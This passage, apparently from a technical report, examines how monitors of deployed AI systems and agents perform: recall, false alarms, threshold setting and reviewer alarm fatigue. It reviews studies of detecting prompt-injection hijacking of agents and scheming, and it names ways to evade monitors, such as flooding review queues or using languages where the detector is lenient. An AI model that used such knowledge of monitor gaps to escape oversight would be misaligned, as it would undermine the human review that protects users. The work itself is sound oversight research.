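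The gain also varies with the underlying language model. With both novelty detectors, it was between 5 and 8 points for five of the six models tested, but only 0.4 points for the largest Gemma model. The researchers suspect that their training settings didn't suit that model.

To see whether training the safety classifier on more kinds of failure would give the same benefit, the researchers left out each of the seven failures in turn, added the other six to the training data, and tested recall on the one left out. Recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but recall on insecure code rose only from zero to 2%. Good recall on one unforeseen failure is therefore a poor predictor of recall on another.

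### What the Swahili test can show

The extra recall came with many more flags on the 500 harmless Swahili conversations. The classifier alone flagged none of them. The monitor that used both novelty detectors had the best average recall but flagged 97.8%. Adding only perplexity to the classifier produced a monitor that flagged about a tenth, with average recall less than three points below the best. Someone who chose among these monitors by recall and the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs would have picked the one that flagged nearly all the Swahili conversations.

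One test set is enough to show that a detector's false-alarm rate on familiar inputs is no guide to its rate on harmless novel ones, but it isn't enough to estimate the second rate in general. The 500 conversations all differ from the reference data in the same way, so as a sample of the new things users might do, they are closer to one example than to 500. The test doesn't show how the detector would respond to the jargon of an unfamiliar profession, a new file format or yesterday's news.

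The distance score's drop from 98.4% to 7.6% after the researchers added 20 Swahili examples has the same limits. It shows that a distance score can adapt quickly to one language when the new examples come from the same translated collection as the test. Swahili speakers may write quite differently from a translation program, and the examples may not help with Yoruba at all. The remaining 7.6% is still several times the rate on familiar conversations.

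Chen and colleagues ran a second test of harmless novelty, this time without translation, using two harmless collections absent from their reference data, one of everyday sentence-completion problems and one of ordinary requests for help. Across the six language models, the false-alarm rate on harmless inputs ranged from 12% to 92%. Including these inputs among the negatives also sharply lowered the AUROC. For one detector it fell from 0.915 to 0.386, so a random unsafe example usually scored lower than a random harmless one.

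The researchers then adjusted the scores using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. The false-alarm rate fell to at most 4.1%, a large improvement for little labelling. But these examples came from the same harmless collections and the same kinds of danger as the test, and an operator has no examples of an unforeseen danger to adjust with.

### When the threshold meets new tasks

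In MOOD, the 1% false-alarm rate holds by construction, because the researchers set the threshold on the same familiar conversations for which they report the rate. An operator has to set the threshold on past traffic and apply it to future traffic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested how well thresholds carry over from past to future traffic. Gao's monitors are safety classifiers because they learn from labelled examples, but a novelty detector's threshold has to carry over in the same way.

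The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads tool results containing instructions planted by an attacker. Just after the agent reads the planted text, a monitor uses the agent's activations to predict whether it will carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe runs, and as a catch if the monitor flagged any of the unsafe runs. Gao set the thresholds using 100 separate cases before looking at the test results.

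One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. The agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 38 cases. The monitor caught none of these at the threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, and four at the threshold meant to give 10%. It raised no false alarms at either threshold, so both were evidently too high for the test cases.

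Gao's main monitors erred in the opposite direction. Set to a 10% false-alarm rate, one that read activations flagged 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%), and one that also used the visible text flagged 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only about 0.2%. A change of tasks within a single benchmark roughly doubled the false-alarm rate from its intended level.

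These are small samples. Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance, and the test had 38, so Gao labels the result insufficiently supported. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%. The experiment also covers only one agent and one type of attack, and two of Gao's other tests went better. A monitor for high-stakes requests, with an AUROC of 0.957, caught 64% at the 5% setting. A monitor that predicted when a model would refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.935, caught 72%. Both kept their false-alarm rates below 3%.

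Gao also retrained the refusal monitor, optimizing only for performance at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% setting failed badly, so the method isn't reliable. Still, a developer who always keeps the version with the highest AUROC may discard a more useful one.

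### Rare attacks and unseen tools

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) also study agents that follow planted instructions. In the published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test examples, and no evaluation varied that share. They therefore trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and calculated their precision at lower attack rates.

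One detector used the names of the tools an agent called and simple features of its behaviour, such as the number of calls. It had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct alarm. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

Abbasi and colleagues did the usual base-rate calculation but also varied the type of harmless session. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless examples that are easy to mistake for attacks. With attacks still at 2%, precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A supplier can triple the reported precision by testing on ordinary harmless sessions instead of hard negatives.

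New tools had a larger effect. The researchers hid the names of known tools during testing, so the detectors had to treat them as unknown, and kept the thresholds unchanged. When every tool was unknown, the false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the combined detector and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that read the sequence of calls. In normal tests, both ranked sessions better than a simple detector that ignored tool names, but they lost that advantage once about half the calls involved unknown tools.

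Much of this came from a flaw in training, which had included no unknown tools, so the detectors' response to one was arbitrary. Randomly hiding tool names during training kept the neural network's false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%. Another detector avoided this flaw because it represented each step by the meaning of its text, but its threshold was also unreliable. When the researchers left one subject area at a time out of its training, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three areas, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

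The detectors trained on AgentDrift did even worse on another benchmark, AgentDojo, where none beat chance (AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52). A detector that read the full text reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, but it could have relied on five fixed attack phrases, at least one of which appeared in nearly every hijacked session and in no harmless one. A near-perfect score may mean only that the detector has learned the quirks of a dataset.

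AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, transferred much better. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, and it needed no training on either benchmark. With an open model, it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would be under 10%. With a Claude model, its estimated precision was 32% on AgentDojo but 5% on AgentDrift.

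AgentDrift is harsher than most deployments in one respect, because its subject areas share no tools. An operator that adds a few tools a month would see a milder version of the problem, but would still need to check the threshold on its own traffic, as Abbasi and colleagues advise.

### Measurements to ask for

An operator should ask for a detector's recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold it plans to use, and should fix that threshold before the test. It should also ask for recall on each kind of failure separately, because an average of 45.7% can come from 90% on one kind and less than 1% on another.

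Both rates should be per task, because repeated checks compound, and the supplier has to define a task. In Gao's results, detection depended heavily on the definition. When a case was one attempt, a monitor that read the visible text caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% setting. When a case was ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38, partly because ten chances of a false alarm require a higher threshold. If an agent retries failed jobs, the operator needs to know whether each retry counts as part of the same task or as a new one.

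A novelty detector needs at least one separate test on harmless novel inputs, and preferably several. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model, although it studies safety classifiers that detect when users ask Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The researchers measured false alarms separately on prompts unrelated to cyberattacks, hard negatives, conversations of several turns and very long inputs. They included no long inputs in training, and found that earlier designs trained on short inputs performed badly on long ones. A supplier of a novelty detector could likewise leave one language, profession or set of tools out of the reference data at a time, and report the false-alarm rate on each omitted group.

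When danger is rare, nearly all flags are false, so the operator can check the supplier's overall false-alarm rate by running the detector silently on live traffic for a few weeks and counting the flags, without labelling any of them. This doesn't measure recall, the share of real dangers that the detector flags.

Results by language and field matter because a few users can produce most of the flags. Suppose 1% of a service's conversations are in Swahili, and a detector flags 98.4% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate of about 2% may look tolerable, but half the flags come from Swahili speakers. In Gao's test at the 5% setting, the text-reading monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14% on tasks that used the messaging program Slack. The Slack rate is based on only 2 cases out of 14, and a breakdown needs enough cases in each group to be reliable.

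Finally, every rate needs a confidence interval. If a supplier tests 10,000 harmless conversations and the detector flags one, the estimated false alarm rate is one in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, that means about 25 to 5,600 false alarms a day. The interval should usually be wider if many of the conversations came from the same users. The supplier can calculate it by resampling whole users instead of single conversations, much as Abbasi and colleagues resampled whole groups of agent runs that shared a user task.

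## Setting the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its recall and its false-alarm rate, so an operator who has measured both still has to choose a threshold. The operator can weigh the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss, set a limit on false alarms and get as much recall as that limit allows, or flag only as many inputs as its reviewers can judge. The first method takes the most information and gives the most complete answer.

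### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose a review costs c and reviewing a dangerous input prevents a loss of L. If an input has probability p of being dangerous, reviewing it saves pL on average, so the review is worthwhile when p exceeds c/L. If a review costs $5 and a miss costs $1 million, any input with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of being dangerous is worth reviewing.

A novelty detector produces a score, not a probability. Signal detection theory, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces to work during the Second World War, connects the two. Each score has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among dangerous inputs than among the rest. Multiplying an input's prior odds of danger by this ratio gives its odds once the score is known. Setting those odds equal to the break-even odds, c to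 L − c, gives the lowest likelihood ratio that justifies a review:

S = [(1 − π) / π] × [c / (L − c)]

Here π is the base rate. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) give a more general version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. They point out that S is the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold, which is the recall gained per unit increase in the false-alarm rate.

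In the example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, 10 of them dangerous, S is about 5. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as recall rises at least five times as fast as the false-alarm rate.

The example's detector flags 198,005 conversations a day. Reviewing them all would cost about 990,000 dollars, and catching the five dangerous ones among them is worth 5 million. A lower threshold might flag 3% of familiar conversations instead of 1%, and 60% of novel ones instead of 50%. The detector would then flag 414,006 conversations a day, at a cost of 2.07 million dollars, and catch six dangerous ones, worth 6 million. The operator should leave the threshold where it was, even though the lower one would still be profitable overall, because the extra 216,001 reviews would cost 1.08 million dollars and prevent one miss worth 1 million.

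These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every dangerous conversation they read. At 140 reviews per person per day, or about three and a half minutes each, 198,005 flags need 1,415 reviewers. The scheme pays for itself only if they recognise at least 19.8% of the dangerous conversations, since 990,000 is 19.8% of 5 million. Even that may be hard, because an average reviewer would meet one dangerous conversation in 283 working days. If reviewers recognise only half, the average review prevents half as much loss, and S doubles to 10.

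Swets and colleagues use the inspection of aircraft wings to show why the consequences of errors can't determine the threshold alone. A missed crack endangers passengers and a false alarm costs money, which favours a low threshold. But cracks are so rare that even fairly strict thresholds tend to produce an "unworkable" number of false alarms. Inspectors also don't necessarily apply a consistent threshold. In a US Air Force study from the 1970s, 121 technicians examined 149 metal specimens with ultrasound, and their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

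A threshold can also become wrong when it is used under new conditions. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, then left them unchanged when doctors began using the same tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If only the infection rate changes, S falls from about 3,000 to about 1. An AI company makes the same mistake if it copies a threshold from one product to another where danger is much rarer.

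### Putting a price on a catastrophe

The price of 1 million dollars per miss is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Price of a miss | Review if the chance of danger exceeds | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Reviewing the 198,005 flags costs twice what it can save |
| $1 million | 1 in 200,000 | Reviewing the flags pays if reviewers recognise at least 19.8% of dangerous cases |
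| $10 million | 1 in 2 million | Reviewing all 10 million conversations pays |

The last row holds by a narrow margin. Reviewing the 9.8 million conversations that the detector doesn't flag would cost about 49 million dollars, and catching the five dangerous ones among them would be worth 50 million. Reviewing everything would take 71,429 people. An error in the base rate matters as much as an error in the price, because S rises tenfold if dangerous conversations are ten times rarer than the operator thought. For unforeseen failures, nobody knows either number to within a factor of ten.

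The method also works without monetary values. In a worked example from the National Academies, early detection of a disease gains a patient 0.5 years of life, and a false alarm carries a risk equivalent to losing 0.05 years. One early detection therefore offsets up to ten false alarms. An AI operator could likewise ask how many wasted reviews it would accept to prevent one leak of a customer's data.

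This works less well for a catastrophe. A price of 1 million dollars per miss could describe failures that each cost about that much, or failures that are nearly all trivial except for one in 10,000 that does 10 billion dollars of damage. The average is the same, but a company might absorb the losses in the first case and cause a disaster in the second. If every miss could cost 10 billion dollars, the rule would require reviewing anything with more than a 1 in 2 billion chance of danger, which in practice means everything. No company could hire that many reviewers, so the rule would be useless for setting a threshold.

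Any threshold implies a price for a missed danger, even if the operator never names one. An operator that declines to review flags with a 1 in 39,600 chance of danger is acting as if a miss cost less than about 198,000 dollars. Calculating this implied cost is probably the best use of the rule where catastrophes are possible, since managers who can't price a disaster may still recognise that a figure is far too low. If they can agree on a range of costs, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* recommends scoring classifiers only over the thresholds that the range allows.

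### Fixing a false-alarm budget

An operator that can't estimate the base rate or how bad a miss would be can still set a threshold by deciding how many false alarms it will tolerate. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes its aim as maximizing the probability of detection while keeping the false-alarm probability at or below a limit, α, when the base rate is unknown.

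For a single detector, the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps false alarms within the budget, because lowering the threshold never reduces recall. The operator can find this threshold without dangerous examples, but needs them to compare detectors. A budget also makes the workload predictable. In the example, limiting false alarms to 0.1% of all harmless traffic, including unfamiliar conversations, allows about 10,000 a day, enough work for 72 reviewers.

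A budget can be very wasteful, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it. The example has 200,000 harmless novel conversations a day, so 10,000 false alarms cover at most 5% of them, even if the detector never flags a familiar one. This detector can't tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty, so its recall can't exceed 5% either. It would catch one dangerous conversation every two days while about 19 others got through. At 1 million dollars per miss, each dollar spent on review would save about ten dollars, so the operator should loosen the budget.

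### Flagging what reviewers can judge

The remaining procedure sets the threshold by review capacity. An operator with 20 reviewers who can each judge 140 cases a day flags the day's 2,800 highest-scoring conversations. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) consider this the realistic description of how operators choose. In their view, review capacity determines the false-alarm budget, rather than a target for precision.

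If traffic doubles, a fixed flag rate doubles the reviewers' work, while a fixed number of flags halves the share of conversations that anyone reads. The fixed number does keep reviewers from being swamped, which is an advantage if overloaded people stop paying attention.

The drawback is that the threshold depends on the day's other conversations. A conversation that would be reviewed on a quiet Sunday may not be reviewed on a busy Monday. An attacker could exploit this by filling the queue with thousands of strange but harmless inputs. Staff cuts also raise the threshold without anyone deciding to accept more risk, so an operator should record the threshold and the reason for each change, including commercial reasons. The operator also can't rank a day's conversations until the day is over. To respond sooner, it has to use the threshold that would have produced 2,800 flags the day before,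 and accept that the number of flags will vary.

If the 2,800 top-scoring conversations are all novel, about one of the 70 dangerous conversations that take place each week will reach a reviewer. Such a small team would do better against an outbreak. If 10,000 dangerous conversations arrived in one day, about 130 would be among the 2,800.

The operator can also choose its review capacity. If each miss costs 1 million dollars and reviewers recognize every real case, a reviewer who costs 700 dollars a day and reads 140 of these flags prevents about 7,000 dollars in losses a day on average. An operator that believes those figures should keep hiring until another reviewer would cost more than the losses they would prevent. At that point, setting the threshold by review capacity gives the same result as setting it by weighing costs.

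### How many harmless cases certify a threshold

With a budget, the operator sets the threshold from a sample of harmless cases and needs to know how large the sample must be. The strictest threshold it can take from the sample is the highest score in it. This threshold breaks the budget α only if every case in the sample happened to score below the level that a share α of all harmless cases exceed. For m independent cases, the probability of that is (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring it to be no more than δ gives

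m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Gao uses this formula to decide whether a monitor's threshold can be certified at all. With δ = 0.05, for 95% confidence, it gives:

| False-alarm budget | Independent harmless cases needed | False alarms allowed a day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

An operator that only just meets these minimums gets a very cautious threshold. The highest of 59 scores has an expected false-alarm rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%, so most of a 5% budget goes unused and recall falls. A larger sample lets the operator set a lower threshold with the same confidence. For a 5% budget, Gao could use the second-highest score from 100 cases or the 12th-highest from 372.

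A busy service can collect 29,956 conversations in minutes, and it hardly needs to label them. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a random sample of that size has only a 3% chance of containing one. Independent cases are harder to collect, because repeated attempts at one task, or many conversations from one user, don't count separately. In a test of agents that operate a customer-management website, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% false-alarm budget, which needs 29, so the procedure set no usable threshold. The monitor raised no alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

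*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) applies the same minimum to each class separately. By that standard, certifying that a detector misses no more than 5% of dangerous inputs takes at least 59 independent dangerous examples, and more if the detector misses any of them. Operators don't have 59 examples of a failure that no one has foreseen, so they can certify a detector's false-alarm rate but not its recall.

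The certificate also applies only to traffic like the sample. Gao's thresholds for a 10% budget had passed this test, but they produced roughly twice the intended rate on new tasks. This problem is especially serious for a novelty detector, because harmless inputs that first appear next month are by definition missing from last month's sample. The operator can take a fresh sample every week, but between samples it must assume that nothing important has changed.

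### When too many cases share the top score

Some monitors can't meet a strict false-alarm budget however large the sample. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors in which a language model rates each message for suspicion from 1 to 10. If 4% of harmless cases get a 10, any threshold that flags the 10s has a false-alarm rate of at least 4%, and the only stricter choice is to flag nothing. Several of their monitors could not meet a 10% budget on one type of attack, and some flagged well over half of the harmless cases at their strictest setting.

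If 4% of inputs tied for the highest score, the example service would get at least 400,000 flags a day. A detector that measures distance between activations rarely has this problem because its scores are finely graded, but a developer can create it by rounding or capping the scores.

The standard Neyman–Pearson remedy is to choose among tied cases at random. With 4% tied and a budget of 1%, the operator would flag a quarter of the ties. This keeps to the budget but misses three quarters of the dangerous cases with the top score. Breaking the ties with more information is usually better, for instance by averaging several ratings or adding a second score. Pramod and colleagues averaged five ratings for most of their monitors, but this evidently still left too many ties for some of those monitors.

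### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn any detector's score into a p-value, the probability that a familiar input would look at least as unusual. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start by setting aside n familiar examples that the developer did not use to build the detector. For each new input, they count how many of these examples look at least as unusual, then calculate

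p = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

With 999 examples, an input more unusual than all but four of them gets a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the input is familiar, the chance of a p-value this low is at most 0.5%, whatever model produced the score.

The operator could flag every input below a fixed p-value, which limits the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs. Bates and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts a batch of m inputs from the lowest p-value to the highest. For a target rate q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no greater than kq/m, and flags the first k inputs.

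In the example, m is 10 million. If q is 10% and the procedure flags 200,000 conversations, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.002. The lowest possible p-value with n held-out examples is 1/(n + 1), so 499 examples are enough to reach that cut-off. Rarer novelty takes far more data. To flag only ten of the 10 million conversations at the same q, the operator would need p-values of one in 10 million, which would take about 10 million held-out examples.

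Controlling this rate does little to improve precision. A "false discovery" is a familiar input that gets flagged, so flagging a harmless novel input counts as a success. Suppose the procedure flags all 200,010 novel conversations in the example, and familiar ones make up 10% of its flags. It meets its target exactly, but only about one flag in 22,200 is dangerous. The procedure also loosens its cut-off when more inputs look novel. If a new use for the service became popular and tripled the number of novel conversations, reviewers would get three times as many of those and up to three times as many familiar ones.

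Even for its own target, the guarantee holds only on average over all the held-out samples an operator might have drawn, and the operator's one sample may produce more false alarms than the average. With 1,600 held-out examples and a nominal rate of 1%, Bates and colleagues find that the real false-alarm rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5%. Their adjusted p-values hold for the operator's own sample with a chosen confidence, but reduce recall somewhat. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

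The p-values also all depend on the same held-out examples, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If those examples happen to look unusually ordinary, every new input looks stranger than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, but that Fisher's test, a standard way to check whether a batch contains any novelty at all, does not, and they provide a correction. With three times as many new inputs as held-out examples, an uncorrected Fisher test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time. By their formula, an operator that used this test to check 10 million conversations a day against 100,000 held-out examples would get a false alarm on 43% of days with no novelty.

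More recent work addresses some of these limits. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the false discovery rate is an average, and looks for bounds on the actual share of false discoveries. That share matters to a team because on a bad day it can be higher than the average.

All of this assumes that familiar inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the held-out examples. When ordinary traffic drifts, familiar inputs get low p-values and false flags rise above the target. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) reports that its procedure kept false flags below the target under certain shifts, but an operator can't know in advance that its traffic will shift in one of those ways.

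### Adjusting the threshold from human labels

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, also propose a method that uses reviewers' judgements to adjust the threshold while the detector runs. Their "false positive" is a novel input that the detector lets through, which is a miss rather than a false alarm. They aim to keep such misses below a limit, such as 5% of novel inputs, with as little human work as possible. They were reacting to the common practice of setting a threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs through, which missed between 60% and 96% of novel inputs on a standard image benchmark.

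The method begins by sending every input to a person, who labels it familiar or novel. From these labels it estimates the share of novel inputs that each possible threshold would miss, and adds a margin for uncertainty. Once a threshold keeps the estimate plus the margin below 5%, the system adopts it and sends people only a random fraction of the inputs that score below it. Labels on those inputs are needed to estimate how many novel ones the threshold misses. If the fraction is one in five, each novel input found this way counts as five. As labels accumulate, the margin shrinks and the threshold can rise.

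In simulations, reaching the first usable threshold took about 1,770 inputs when 20% were novel and about 14,200 when 2.5% were, or roughly 350 novel inputs in both cases. At that rate, the example service, where 2% of conversations are novel, would need people to label about 17,700 conversations, a manageable 126 days of work for one reviewer.

Running the detector takes much more work. To miss no more than 5% of novel conversations, the service would have to flag at least 190,000 of them a day. The researchers also labelled a fifth of the unflagged inputs, which here would mean almost 2 million more reviews a day. The operator could instead sample one in 1,000, about 9,800 a day, but the estimates would be much less certain.

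An operator might prefer to limit misses of dangerous inputs and ignore harmless novelty. If setting the threshold this way also took about 350 examples, and one conversation in a million were dangerous, people would first have to read about 350 million conversations, which is every conversation on the service for 35 days.

Vishwakarma and colleagues guarantee the limit on misses only while the novel inputs keep coming from the same distribution. The guarantee holds if familiar traffic increases or the mix of familiar and novel inputs changes, but it breaks when a new kind of novelty appears, which is what the operator fears. The old labels then make the system overconfident. The researchers therefore use only the most recent labels, such as those from the last 5,000 novel inputs. In their simulations, a shorter window detected a change sooner but gave a less efficient threshold, and misses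 still exceeded the limit for a while after each change. A more cautious version discards its labels when it detects a change and sends everything to people again, which few large services could staff.

The method also depends on correct labels. If tired reviewers mark novel inputs in the random sample as familiar, the system underestimates how many it misses and raises the threshold, so even fewer novel inputs reach a person.

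### One threshold, unequal burdens

A false-alarm budget α for all traffic limits only the average false-alarm rate. If a group produces a share g of harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate can reach α/g before that group alone uses up the budget. Under a 1% budget, a detector could flag every conversation in a language that makes up 0.5% of harmless traffic and use only half the budget.

Users in some professions can be flagged as disproportionately as speakers of some languages. Suppose toxicologists hold 10,000 of the example's 10 million daily conversations, and the detector flags half of them because their vocabulary is rare in the reference data. Those 5,000 flags are only 2.5% of the day's total, so the operator might never notice. But a toxicologist who uses the service ten times a week would be flagged about five times a week. Depending on how the operator handles flags, each one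 could mean a refused answer, a handover to a weaker model, or a stranger reading a confidential conversation. In Gao's test, flags were similarly concentrated, on a small scale, in the tasks that used Slack.

An operator can set a separate budget for each group, but every group then needs its own sample. For 20 languages with a 0.1% budget each, the minimum is 20 × 2,995, or 59,900 independent cases. But each language still has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its budget, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident about all 20 together, the operator needs 5,989 cases for each. The operator can easily collect that many for widely used languages, but may not be able to for a small profession, and may not know which users belong to it.

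Raising the threshold for one group also lowers recall for that group, and an attacker who learns that the detector is more lenient in Swahili can write in Swahili. A better first step is to add harmless examples from the group to the reference data, as Feng and colleagues did. The detector then treats the group's ordinary conversations as normal without a change in threshold, so it can still flag a conversation that is unusual even for that group.

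## Experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms

A flag prevents harm only if the person who reads it recognises the danger. In the example service, with each miss costing 1 million dollars, reviewing the flags paid off only if reviewers recognised at least 19.8% of the dangerous conversations they read. For decades, psychologists have studied how people respond to alarms that are often wrong, mostly by testing students in simulated control rooms and driving simulators.

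Alarm fatigue is a fall in the speed, care or frequency of people's responses after many alarms that needed no action. It is a change in behaviour, so a reviewer who feels exhausted but still reads every case carefully doesn't have it. Neither does one who skimmed from the first day. To show that alarm fatigue has occurred, a researcher has to compare responses to equally good alarms before and after a run of false ones, or between people who have and haven't been through such a run. The definition leaves the cause open, and there are at least four candidates:

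| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory overload | Alarms and other work compete for limited attention | Responses get worse as alarms or other tasks increase, even if most alarms are true |
| Learned distrust | False alarms lower people's opinion of the system | Responses get worse with each person's experience of false alarms, and stay poor for a while after the system improves |
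| Reasonable response to low precision | People judge that most alarms aren't worth the effort | Responses depend on precision, stakes and effort, and change as soon as people learn that these have changed |
| Failure to see rare targets | People look, but expect to find nothing | People miss real cases they have opened, and miss more of them the rarer they are |

The right remedy depends on the cause. Discarding half the alarms at random would relieve overload but leave precision unchanged, so reviewers who ignore alarms because nearly all are false would have no reason to change. Overload, distrust and low precision can all lead reviewers to leave alarms unopened, which shows up in a log. A failure to see rare targets is harder to notice, because the log would show every case as opened even if the reviewer overlooked the danger.

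### Response rates follow precision

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

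Matching is a strange strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 25% of them, they will be right 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). If they ignored every alarm, they would be right 75% of the time but miss every real danger.

*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses for accurate tracking and for quick responses to warnings. Response times were short when precision, the share of warnings that were true, was high, and mostly long when it was low. At intermediate precision, responses fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. Most responses were still fast when 39% of the warnings were true, but most were slow at 25%. Getty and colleagues found these strategies essentially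 optimal, given the bonuses and penalties.

In the first experiment in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 people did arithmetic in a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. In every condition, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, which moved precision from 10% to 90%. By the second half of the experiment, people responded to about 16% of alarms at 10% precision and to nearly all of them at 70% or 90%.

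These averages look like matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. A review team's average response rate could hide the same split, with a few people reading every alarm and several who have stopped responding.

These results fit the idea that people respond reasonably to low precision. Manzey and colleagues' participants lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm and had no way to check an alarm, so their best strategy below 50% precision was to ignore every alarm. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic.

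But what is reasonable for a reviewer can be wrong for the operator. The operator of the example service can gain from having someone read a flag with a 1 in 39,600 chance of being right. A reviewer who reads 140 such flags a day, though, has about a 46% chance of going a 220-day working year without seeing a dangerous one. A reviewer who marked every flag harmless without reading it would be very fast and right more than 99.99% of the time, so an operator that measures accuracy and speed rewards this behaviour.

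### When people can check an alarm

Being able to check an alarm matters a great deal, and reviewers of AI conversations can do so by reading the conversation. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic. Even at 10% precision, participants checked most alarms and made the right decision on 98% of them. Nobody in that group came close to ignoring all the alarms. The researchers had expected people to skip the check when alarms were nearly always false.

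Because of this care, people in the groups with a precision of 50% or less completed 19% less arithmetic than similar groups in the first experiment. People also treated the same risk differently depending on the type of error. With 90% precision, many skipped the check and accepted a 10% chance of responding to a false alarm, but with 10% precision they wouldn't accept a 10% chance of ignoring a true one. The points system gave them no reason for this difference, and the researchers suggest that people may find it easier to forgive themselves for obeying a wrong alarm than for ignoring a right one.

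A third experiment nearly doubled the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less. Giving another 60 people an extra task to do at the same time had a larger effect. Those whose alarms had 10% precision ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than nine in ten. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

The last experiment supports the overload explanation, because neglect increased while precision stayed the same. Neglect could still be a reasonable response, though, since a busier person gives up more by stopping to check. In either case, operators can expect more neglect from people who handle flags on top of another job.

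The good results with checking probably overstate how well human reviewers of AI systems would do, because the image of the container always showed whether the alarm was correct, while a conversation or a log of an agent's actions may not. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using a language model to annotate the records. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In the rest, even a reviewer who read every line up to the failure would have found none. These were mostly ordinary failures at research and programming tasks, so the share may differ for dangerous behaviour.

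### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is taking no action while it is silent. For a novelty detector, compliance means taking flagged conversations seriously, and reliance means leaving unflagged ones alone. Meyer proposed that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance.

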